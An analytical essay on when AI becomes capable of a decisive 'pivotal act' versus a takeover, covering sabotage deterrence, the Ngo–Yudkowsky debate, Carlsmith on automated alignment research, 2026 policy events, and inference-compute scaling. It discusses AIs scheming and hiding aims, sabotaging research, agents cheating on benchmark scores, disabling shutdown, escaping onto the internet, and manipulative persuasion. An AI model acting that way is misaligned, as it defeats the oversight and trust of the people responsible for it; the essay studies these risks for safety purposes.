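In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a different way to hold back AI projects. They expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to gain unilateral dominance through AI, using anything from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. A state that knows its project will be sabotaged has little reason to start it. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

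The three authors think this already describes the position of the major powers, because large AI projects are easy to disrupt. If so, the first step of Yudkowsky's argument is too strong. A state can damage a large, conspicuous building full of delicate equipment without being cleverer than its rival. Their strategy would need good intelligence about what the rival is building and a credible means of disrupting it, and the major powers have a fair amount of both without advanced AI.

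A threat of sabotage is not yet a pivotal act, because the victim can rebuild and the attacker has to watch and strike indefinitely. The threat also weakens as projects get smaller, move underground or spread over many sites. A state might misjudge its rival's progress and attack too late, or attack a harmless project. The rival may also retaliate against targets other than data centres. A balance of threats can last a long time, as nuclear deterrence has, but it can also break down within a week.

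A very capable AI might turn the threat into a decisive act by disabling every rival project at once and keeping them disabled. But such an AI would also be well placed to disable whatever its developers might use to switch it off. Apart from nanotechnology, this candidate has the most in common with a takeover. Critch's worries about companies that plan to attack their competitors also apply most directly to it.

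### Frightening the people in charge

Ngo's other suggestion was to produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger compelling enough to scare the world's key decision-makers into slowing AI progress. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently compelling arguments would amount to superhuman manipulation, which he considered just about the worst domain for trying to align an AI.

This reply applies better to arguments than to demonstrations. If an AI breaks into a hospital's computers under controlled conditions and an expert confirms it, a minister who hears about it doesn't have to trust what the AI says. The AI needs only the ability it is demonstrating. An AI that could persuade any minister with words alone would be more worrying, because it could presumably persuade them of false conclusions too.

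Some of that persuasive ability already exists. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. AI has reached this level, at least in these settings, without anything like a takeover. This is still not good news for the usable window, since people once hoped that AIs would become useful engineers long before they became good at influencing people. Success with donors also doesn't show that an AI could change a government's policy, because officials have advisers and the other side can use persuasive AI too.

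### The demonstrations of 2026

The events of 2026 partly test Ngo's suggestion, because the attack on Hugging Face served as an unplanned demonstration. At the start of December, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk and related subjects, argued that the Hugging Face hacks and the resignation of Jacob Coxon had done more than any other events to build support for action in the US Congress. Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, warned as he left in September that AI could kill everyone.

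On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Within two days, the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) collected experts' assessments of these commitments. Industry leaders were now asking for some of what Yudkowsky had considered outside the range of acceptable politics five years earlier, though their proposals were much milder than a halt.

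Governments have responded mostly with promises. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported at the end of September that President Trump and six companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At another meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by that date. Neither the accord nor these later commitments limit how capable a model the companies may build.

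Diplomacy between the United States and China went a little further than Yudkowsky's reading of history would suggest, but not nearly as far as Ngo's joint project would need. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in September the two governments agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. In a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use it to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.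 Even a working channel would depend on each country reporting its own accidents, whereas Ngo's idea was that each could check on the other.

Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their 19 November meeting in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's account, in which Xi also spoke of keeping AI under human control. But at the regional summit in Shenzhen that week, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else that might stifle the technology.

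Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. China had threatened countermeasures. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said after the meeting that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported pledges of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The two governments are unlikely to open their data centres to joint inspection soon while each is trying to outpace the other.

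Wiblin cites polling in which 67 per cent of Americans said AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly. Four in five, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development. After the November elections, the Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes needed to pass the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto, though, would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives.

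So the public is already largely persuaded, but one person can still block the law. This makes the persuasion study less encouraging for Ngo's suggestion. Persuading another ten million voters might change little before the next election, and an AI that tried to change a president's mind instead would be doing what Yudkowsky feared.

This is only a partial test, because the hacks did limited damage, nobody designed them to persuade a sceptic, and five months is a short time for legislation. Wiblin guesses that it will take another demonstration at least as shocking to change Trump's mind or win a majority large enough to override him. For example, an AI might seek power over a long period, disable critical infrastructure, prove impossible to shut down fully, or even cause a pandemic. He urges people to draft good laws now, because politicians may be ten or a hundred times more willing to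 act in the weeks after such an event, and many of those writing the rules will know little about the subject.

A more frightening demonstration generally requires a more dangerous system. If decision-makers will act only after an AI has nearly escaped control, the AI that persuades them will be close to the takeover threshold, and the next one may be past it. If a less alarming demonstration would persuade them, a weaker system is enough. The response in 2026 suggests that a serious hack by several hundred agents is enough to get voluntary commitments and international talks, but not a binding limit on AI progress.

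Some people who once put more emphasis on competition have become more alarmed. Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* and now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay published on 22 November that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, responded by asking how many more warnings lawmakers would need and calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

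### Christiano's alternative

Christiano thinks the search for a single act is misguided. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that many aligned AI systems can lower the risk from an unaligned one without any particular system doing something decisive. They can advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up what he calls the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively.

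He uses "free energy" to mean easy opportunities that nobody has yet taken. An AI that escapes onto today's internet would find poorly protected computers to run on and profitable schemes that no one has tried. If aligned AIs have already secured those computers and other businesses are already making those profits, an escaped AI has to compete for every resource. It then gains power more slowly, and people have longer to notice it. Using up free energy in this way raises the capability threshold for takeover.

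Christiano also thinks that a company able to force a limit on computers everywhere could dictate a new world order, and that states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. Someone would need to be extremely confident about how governments behave to prefer that route to ordinary political influence. He admits that a strong international policy on AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he considers it much more likely than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chances would allow.

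Gradual improvement could work, but only if it continues until very little risk is left. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that. The total risk over all future years is then about 19 per cent, although no single year's work was pivotal. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent a year, the total over twenty years would be 88 per cent. If the risk fell quickly but then stayed at 1 per cent a year, the total over a century would still be about 63 per cent.

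Yudkowsky's objection to building weak systems applies here too. Five careful companies with well-behaved AIs do not prevent a sixth from building a dangerous one. Christiano's answer has to be that the world would be prepared for the sixth company's AI by then. That is plausible if the AI needs to steal money and computing power for months before it can do much. But the attack in *AGI Ruin* needs only one order of DNA and one gullible person, so the defenders would have to check every order at every laboratory and never miss. Aligned AIs could do much of that checking, but someone would have to require all the laboratories to use them.

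Wiblin recommends several steps that Congress could take over the next two years without having to override a veto. It could pass measures that both parties already support, such as protecting models from theft, and put money for AI oversight into budget bills that a president would find hard to reject. It could also question company staff under oath about what they are training and which safety tests they have not published. He expects these steps to help but not to be enough. At a minimum, he wants governments to slow the race while AIs are still around human level, to give companies time to test their models and improve their alignment methods.

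## Do useful abilities arrive before dangerous ones?

Slowing down near human level helps only if AIs at that level can do valuable safety work but cannot take over. In his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo gave a reason to expect this. He agreed that people would find it very difficult to align AIs of unlimited capability, but he expected AIs to be doing most of the research by then, so people might never have to face the hardest version of the problem themselves. He proposed a breakthrough in alignment research as the pivotal act.

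A breakthrough alone doesn't stop anyone, because a careless company can ignore it. It becomes pivotal if every developer adopts the new method, or if the first group uses it to build an aligned AI strong enough to stop the others. Ngo's proposal therefore has two steps, and it is attractive because the AI that takes the first step might not need to be dangerous. Yudkowsky objected that if people could safely get alignment research out of an AI, it would make more sense to first perform some other pivotal act that needed less alignment.

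### Why training might favour understanding

Ngo thought people want power largely because seeking it resembles what their ancestors evolved to do. Those ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment and compete for position in a tribe. They also had to relearn what their parents knew, because genes pass on very little of what a person learns. Ngo argued that this "genetic bottleneck" made people much better at taking on new tasks.

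A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, develops differently. Developers can copy everything it has learned into a new system, and they can train it on text and mathematics instead of on staying alive. Ngo therefore expected AIs to become far better than people at understanding the world before they became far better at seeking power. He thought alignment research needs less "agency" (large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them for a long time) than a takeover does. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, seemed to support his view because it could do a range of reasoning tasks but could not stay coherent for long.

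On this view, the takeover threshold is far above human level, and an AI could make the breakthrough well before reaching it. Yudkowsky accepted much of the history, including the bottleneck, but denied that it was the only reason a clever mind would seek power. He said that removing five reasons for a disaster does not help much if two harder ones remain.

Ngo also imagined an AI scientist trained only on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might reason very well within that time but forget what it was doing after a week, because nobody had trained its long-term memory. Yudkowsky said he would limit an AI's attention span as one precaution, though he did not think such precautions would be enough. He recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) and then handled about 4,000.

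Ngo's scientist now looks less likely to appear by default. Customers pay for AIs that can finish long tasks, so companies train them to do so, and the time horizons that METR measures have grown very quickly. A developer could still build a forgetful scientist on purpose, but it would give up much of what makes AI profitable.

### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky compared Ngo's hope to building a system that drives red cars very well but could not easily be altered to drive blue ones. Driving is the same skill whatever the car's colour, so training that produces the first ability also produces nearly all of the second. He accepted that developers might teach the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but they would then be relying on its aims, which a usable window is meant to make unnecessary.

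The comparison explains what he believed but gives little reason to believe it, because a car's colour makes no difference to driving it. Driving a car and flying a helicopter also have something in common, but most good drivers can't fly a helicopter. Whether science and takeover are more like driving two cars of different colours or like driving a car and flying a helicopter depends on how abilities spread from one task to another.

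Yudkowsky had evidence that learning some tasks can produce abilities in others. People can design cars even though they have no part of the brain for it, as they do for vision. Evolution made their ancestors better at chipping stone axes and outwitting one another, and people with the same kind of brain later built nuclear power stations. In an earlier debate, the economist Robin Hanson expected AI to need separate training in many fields. GPT-3 then generalized more widely, with a simpler design, than even Yudkowsky had argued was likely.

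Yudkowsky told Ngo that anyone who doesn't know what two skills have in common will overestimate how easily one can exist without the other. Ngo replied that ignorance can also cause the opposite mistake, because people lump together abilities whose workings they don't understand. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any thinking creature must both see and hear. Because both biases are plausible, it is hard to give either man's intuition much weight.

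Ngo suggested that developers training an AI to design microscopic machines might be able to compare how much extra reward it gets from starting to model people with how much it gets from becoming a better engineer. If modelling people brings almost no extra reward, training should leave that ability weak. Yudkowsky answered that humans gained the ability to build nuclear power stations as a by-product, even though building them never helped their ancestors have more children. Ngo thought this happened only because each human generation had to learn new goals, and they did not pursue the point further. Companies have since built their businesses on general assistants, which get a great deal of reward for understanding people, so Ngo's comparison would probably be less reassuring today than he hoped.

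Yudkowsky usually regards the gap between a village idiot and Einstein as very narrow on the scale of possible minds, but he made an exception for this question. He said that an AGI at the village idiot's level, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more concerned about one at Einstein's level. Ngo replied that evolution has hardly optimized human brains for science, so it should be much easier to build an AI that matches the best human scientists than one that matches the best human conquerors. Yudkowsky broadly agreed but thought Ngo would overestimate how much easier. He gave the example of John von Neumann, who did great work in mathematics and science but also had political opinions and thought about the general theory of what agents want. However, von Neumann had human ambitions and a human upbringing, and Ngo's point was that an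 AI scientist need not have either.

These remarks put the thresholds in the opposite order from Ngo's. Yudkowsky started to worry at about the level of a great scientist, but he thought a large enough act would need an AI noticeably better than any human at nanoengineering. An AI could become able to take over somewhere between the two. He did not say this order was inevitable. He said that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build almost any kind of mind. But he expected people using present methods to find the dangerous kind first, and somebody to destroy the world before anyone found the safe kind.

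### From theorems to alignment research

Yudkowsky considered some superhuman abilities less dangerous than others. He thought it plausible that a program could become superhuman at formal proofs without much agency. A fairly simple outer procedure could direct the work while a neural network supplied remembered patterns, and neither part would need to reflect on itself. A computer can check the proof, and the theorem need not describe anything on Earth. For these reasons, a pivotal act that required only theorems strongly appealed to him, though he knew of none.

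Science is harder to keep safe, and the two men gave three reasons. People have to understand and judge the results. The AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, so it has to model that world. If it also designs experiments, it has to choose actions for their consequences. An AI that only studied data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would avoid the third problem. Yudkowsky thought this might be less dangerous than active science, but he couldn't think of a pivotal act it would make possible either.

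Yudkowsky placed alignment research beyond even nanoengineering, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a follow-up to *AI for AI safety*, quotes later remarks in which Yudkowsky added game theory, computer security and detailed thinking about how AI can fail. This is worrying because an AI that knows every way a safety measure might fail also knows how to defeat it.

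Carlsmith grants that alignment research covers more dangerous subjects than a narrow biology project would. But he points out that today's models are trained on internet text, which already includes material on psychology, hacking and AI safety itself. A developer who wanted to keep these subjects out of a model would have to abandon the usual way of training it. If a model has already learned them, he thinks the additional risk of using it for alignment research is worth taking.

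Alignment research also consists of many different jobs. Tracing how a model stores a fact requires little psychology, but planning how to control a system that is trying to deceive its makers requires a lot. AI systems may well be able to do the easier jobs before they gain the dangerous abilities. This supports Ngo's argument only if those jobs add up to a breakthrough, and Yudkowsky thought that solving alignment had almost nothing in common with producing machine-checkable proofs.

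### Does important research require dangerous aims?

Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the 2021 discussion, later gave another reason to expect research ability and danger to arrive together. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, described where he and Soares disagreed after a long written exchange. Soares believed there were deep reasons why training an AI to do "needle-moving" research, meaning research that makes a real difference, would be dangerous by default. Karnofsky thought this possible but much less likely than Soares did.

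Soares starts by observing that researchers who are stuck keep asking what they are trying to achieve, and why. An AI that learns to ask this about its work may also ask it about itself, and may conclude that what it "really wants" differs from what its developers trained it to do. A thoughtful person can similarly realize, after years of believing that they cared about one thing, that they cared about another.

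One commenter on Karnofsky's post described spending several weeks trying to prove that a certain mathematical distribution must take a particular form, before becoming convinced that it didn't. Someone in that position has to go back to what the result was for and look for another way to achieve that purpose, rather than just try harder.

The same commenter thought Soares overstated this. He took Soares to believe that intellectual progress is limited by how quickly people notice that a model is wrong and let go of it. The commenter thought the slow part, at least for competent researchers, was finding useful pieces of a correct model among an enormous number of possibilities. If the commenter is right, an AI could do much of that search while people decided when to give up and what to try next. If Soares is right, progress would still be limited by how quickly people made those decisions.

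Asking what a lemma was for is also very different from asking what you want from life. Employees ask what their tasks are for every day, and few quit as a result. But an AI that works for months without supervision would have to ask broader and broader versions of that question, and Soares's argument requires only that the AIs doing the most important research eventually ask what they themselves want.

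Soares's argument is about an AI's aims, while the takeover threshold is about its abilities. Even if he is right, there could be a range of ability in which an AI does important research and wants to take over but cannot. That window would still be usable, but the AI would have a reason to spoil the research or hold back its best ideas. Soares expects AIs to acquire dangerous aims around when their research starts to matter, whereas Karnofsky thinks useful research could come first with some ways of training.

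### Carlsmith's case that the research ability comes first

Carlsmith applies to alignment research his idea of a "sweet spot", in which AIs can greatly improve safety but cannot yet disempower humanity. His goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He thinks people should aim for this before they try to align a superintelligence, because it is probably much easier and would help with the harder task.

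He expects any AI able to escape human control to also be able to do alignment research as well as the best human experts. An AI that took over would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself, or the smarter systems it built might not share its aims. So somebody will probably have an AI capable of this research for at least some time before a loss of control.

This supports Ngo's claim that useful abilities arrive before dangerous ones, but it doesn't show how long the interval between them lasts. A company might have such an AI for two years or for two weeks. An AI might also take over first and leave the research until later, if it could take over using only copies of itself, without a smarter successor. Carlsmith also wants governments and companies to restrain the development of more capable AI in the meantime, because he thinks frantic alignment research during an explosion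 of AI progress would be extremely dangerous.

Having a capable AI also doesn't guarantee getting good work out of it. Carlsmith divides alignment research into "empirical" research, which people can check by running experiments, as in biology or physics, and "conceptual" research, which they can check only by thinking and arguing about it. An argument that a safety plan will still work on a much smarter system is conceptual. People have a good record with empirical research and a poor one with conceptual research, as debates in philosophy show. Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first, then using huge amounts of it to find better ways of checking conceptual research.

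Carlsmith quotes an awkward reply to this from Yudkowsky, who says that people interested in AI safety have argued for ten years over whether to believe him or Christiano, and still haven't settled it, even though both men are honest and human. He asks how the same people would judge the work of "aliens who are possibly lying". He makes an exception for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because people can see and verify the results. That exception is useful to Carlsmith, who would want an automated researcher to do a great deal of interpretability work.

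The danger of lying depends on whether the AI is scheming, meaning that it hides its aims and cooperates only until it can gain power. In 2025 Carlsmith thought that year's models were quite unlikely to be scheming, and he hoped that the first AIs to match top researchers would be built in similar ways. He also doubts that such an AI needs long-term aims of its own. The field works towards a distant goal, but each AI could work on a limited task that ends within a week.

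If the AIs turn out to be schemers, he thinks people should look for another plan first. As a last resort, people might still get some research out of the schemers, but only if they could check the work well enough to detect sabotage, make the AIs do their best, and prevent them from escaping or manipulating anyone in the meantime. He finds this prospect frightening and would want to use the research to get rid of the schemers as soon as possible.

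Carlsmith therefore puts expert-level alignment research below the takeover threshold, but he does not say that an AI between these two levels could carry out a pivotal act. His position is closer to Ngo's than to Yudkowsky's, though he relies much less on AIs being harmless and much more on people being able to check the AIs' work.

### Progress in mathematics

Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to agreement on mathematics, and AI has since become far better at it. In 2021 the best language models still failed many word problems written for schoolchildren. In 2026 Genewein and colleagues included hundreds of AI-produced mathematical manuscripts in their list of recent achievements.

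FrontierMath problems have known answers. In October OpenAI went further and published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, along with an account called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that they include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with prime numbers, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so it would be premature to count all 722 manuscripts as discoveries before mathematicians have read the ones without Lean proofs.

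Ngo can fairly say he roughly predicted this. He expected that training on proofs could make an AI superhuman at mathematics without giving it any aims in the outside world. AIs now do mathematics that would have seemed astonishing in 2021, and none has taken over. But Yudkowsky had already granted that mathematics might be the safe case, and the new theorems have not stopped any dangerous AI project.

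He was willing to imagine a shallow program that did nothing but mathematics, but much of the progress has come from general-purpose models, which also write software and talk to people. If companies get superhuman mathematics by making a general model better at everything, the model may be dangerous even if its mathematics is harmless. This fits the red-car argument better than Ngo's picture of a mind that understands science deeply and does little else. It doesn't prove the argument, because the leading companies want general models and have had little reason to find out how far a narrow one could go.

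The results also don't show that AI can solve alignment by proving theorems. A computer can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions capture what people mean by "safe" or "honest". For example, an AI could give a valid proof that a system will never "harm" anyone, using a definition of harm that leaves out much of what people care about. For this reason, Carlsmith counts choosing the definitions as conceptual research.

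### The automated alignment researchers

An experiment published in August 2026 was a more direct test of the ability Ngo cared about. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to improve the behaviour of other models. The agents proposed training methods and data, and had to improve several safety benchmarks at once without making the model much less capable. The ten failures they worked on included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into doing something its developers trained it to refuse.

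Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents, which ran on the company's model Claude, found fixes for all ten failures. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the researchers had held back and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude had practised on. They also passed a test with Petri, which puts a model through long simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. These checks matter because an agent that tries many methods against the same benchmark can easily find one that improves only the score.

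The agents also outperformed experienced human researchers on deception, closing 85 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20 per cent for the humans. For example, a model that started at 60 out of 100 would have reached 94 with the agents' method and 68 with the humans' method. The agents tested and revised their methods, so some of their advantage may have come from persistence and speed rather than better ideas. That advantage would still matter, because a company could run thousands of such agents.

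This is good evidence for Ngo and Carlsmith's view. Claude, which is plainly unable to take over the world, did useful alignment research and outperformed experts on this task. Anyone who believes that an AI must be scheming before it can do serious science now has to argue either that this wasn't serious science or that Claude was scheming while doing it.

Soares could reasonably choose the first answer. People chose deception and sycophancy as the problems to work on, picked the benchmarks, and decided what would count as success. The agents never had to ask whether they were working on the wrong problem, which is the part of research that Soares thinks makes an AI dangerous. Carlsmith calls this kind of work a "number go up" task and considers it the easiest kind to automate.

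Anthropic had drawn a similar distinction in an earlier experiment, in which agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. This is a small-scale version of people supervising an AI cleverer than they are. The researchers concluded that automated research is already practical where an outcome can be graded. They thought that designing the right tests is now a bigger bottleneck than thinking of methods and trying them. They also found the agents cheating on the score in ways they had not anticipated. Such cheating makes the results wrong even if the agent isn't plotting anything, and in safety research a wrong result may lead people to trust a dangerous system.

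*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, from May 2026, explains why such errors could be hard to catch. If developers train agents to satisfy human reviewers, the mistakes that remain will be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. AI mistakes may not resemble human mistakes, and some AI-generated solutions may rest on arguments that people can't evaluate. Different agents may also make the same mistakes, because they share training data and often the same model.

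Shared mistakes can make a large body of research much less reassuring than it looks. Suppose ten studies all find that a new model is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of missing a fatal flaw. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, it is still one in ten. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that the overall assessment can then be wrong even when no individual piece of evidence is. Human researchers share assumptions too, but ten people who trained at different universities probably have fewer blind spots in common than ten copies of Claude.

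The August experiment didn't test any of this on an AI that was trying to deceive its supervisors. A fix that makes today's models more honest on a benchmark might teach a much more capable, deceptive AI only to recognize the benchmark. Success on models 4.7 times larger is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what would happen with systems that understand the tests better than the people who wrote them.

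A harder test of Soares's view would let the AI choose the problem. Its developers could give it a year's worth of computing and ask it to find the most important flaw in their safety plan, with no benchmark to improve. Ngo's case would be much stronger if the AI found a serious flaw that nobody had thought of, and people could confirm both that the flaw was real and that the AI had no hidden aims. At present, people could probably confirm the flaw, but nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm that an AI has no hidden aims. Developing such a method is one of the things the developers would want the AI's help with.

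## What more or less running compute does to a trained system

More running compute lets a trained model think longer about each problem, work faster, or run as more copies at once. In his 2021 discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that people would soon be able to "crank up" a roughly human-level AGI until it destroyed the world. When Ngo asked whether he meant using more compute on the same data, Yudkowsky said he meant running the system "with larger bounds on the for loops, over more GPUs". A for loop repeats a step in a program a set number of times, so a larger bound lets the system consider more possibilities before it acts.

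### A dial for longer thought

Some programs already had a dial of this kind. Operators of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, can make it look further ahead through possible moves. GPT-3 does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes, so its owner could run more copies of it but could not make any one copy search more deeply. Yudkowsky gave this as one reason to doubt that AGI would look exactly like GPT-3, because he expected that whatever killed everyone would have a dial that made it more dangerous.

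In late 2024, OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, a language model that can give better answers when it uses more running compute. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, which helps it to split up a problem, notice its mistakes and try another approach. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), an ordinary model of similar size would need about ten times as much training compute to match the first reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests. Yudkowsky had found it reassuring that GPT-3, unlike MuZero, couldn't improve its output with more running compute, but this is no longer true of today's language models. How much this matters depends on how much running compute can be added before performance stops improving.

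### Trading training for running

The clearest early measurements come from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect their own two sides of the board. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a network suggests moves and a search examines where they lead. He then varied the size of the search after training to see how much a larger search improved a weaker network's play.

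On the largest board, a network with ten times as much training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. This trade-off held until the search had shrunk to a single position. More search could not make up for less training indefinitely, because each network's results followed an S-shaped curve as the search grew and eventually levelled off. Jones had thought of running compute as much cheaper than training compute, so he was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. On reflection, he thought the reason was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position.

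Training and running compute seem to trade off at a similar rate in language models. Ruiloba Portilla compared published results on a set of hard science questions and found that the best models in one group needed about 111,000 tokens to score 70 per cent, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. He describes this as a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only about 14. Both figures fit an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that a developer can cut training compute by a factor of ten by using 10 to 100 times as much running compute. The increase in running compute is probably smaller than the token counts suggest, because a smaller model usually does less calculation per token.

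How well running compute substitutes for training depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger trained with about nine times as much compute. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one. On some easier tests, the smaller model gained more. On hard problems, running compute is therefore a poor substitute for training, and a pivotal act or a takeover would presumably involve many such problems.

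A developer can also use running compute to make a better model. AlphaZero improves this way, because its search plays better than the network alone and the network then learns from the games the search plays. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that companies could do the same with reasoning models by having them think at length and training a successor on the results. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence that anyone has made this process sustain itself, but trying it is becoming much cheaper. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one widely used set of tests falls about 73-fold a year.

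### Where the returns flatten

Extra running compute helps much more on some tasks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far larger token budgets than usual and let them submit many answers. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, though the test covered only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, going from 64,000 to five million tokens also added about 12 points. But on a set of medical conversations, increasing the budget more than 600-fold added less than half a point, and nearly doubling an already large budget on a software benchmark added a similarly small amount.

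Some of this depends on whether the model can identify correct answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and only 9 when they didn't. On the medical conversations, models sometimes gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A system will therefore gain more from a large compute budget when writing a program, which it can test by running, than when writing a political plan, which it can only judge by rereading.

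Newer models also get more out of large budgets than older ones. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models compared levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. Ruiloba Portilla also found that newer models can usually use more tokens before their scores stop rising, although returns diminished in every period he examined. In a July post, METR (2026) drew a graph in which agents' scores flatten sooner than people's as spending rises, and said this was accurate for most tasks today. People may therefore still gain more than AIs from extra time on a project that takes months.

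This makes it difficult to say how capable a model is without saying how it is used. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) treats success as a result for a particular combination of model, task, tools, available information and budget, rather than as a fixed property of the model. Likewise, a trained model could be below both the pivotal and takeover thresholds on a small budget and above both on a large one.

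### Scores on long simulated tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published results for much longer tasks, including a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that models completed up to 59 per cent more steps when their budgets rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. Better models made much more difference than the tenfold increase in budget. At a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 to 9.8 over eighteen months of new models.

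In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, according to AISI, a newer version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. No model AISI tested finished without a budget of at least 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have missed all of these successes.

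AISI's *More compute, more capability* also estimates time horizons like METR's, but for a success rate of 80 per cent instead of 50. For the leading models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the horizon rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million, a sevenfold increase for twenty times as many tokens. AISI found that software and cybersecurity tasks need roughly five to ten times as many tokens when they take a person ten times as long.

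These results are consistent with the flattening that Ruiloba Portilla found. A score that rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in budget never plateaus, but each gain requires ten times as much compute as the one before. AISI's tasks also have a clear test of success, which is where extra thinking is most likely to help. The results do show that limiting running compute can make a model much less useful for long tasks, and that somebody who removes the limit can very quickly make it much more capable.

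### How many copies?

An estimate of how many copies of a model a group of chips can run starts from the number of tokens the chips can produce per second. This is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the fraction of the time they do useful work, divided by the operations the model needs for each token.

Suppose each chip performs 10^15 operations per second and does useful work 30 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the model needs 2×10^11 operations per token, as it would if it used 100 billion parameters for each token and two operations for each parameter. These are round assumptions, not figures for any particular system. Each chip would then produce 1,500 tokens per second. A copy of the model running at 10 tokens per second writes a few times faster than people speak.

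| | 16 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
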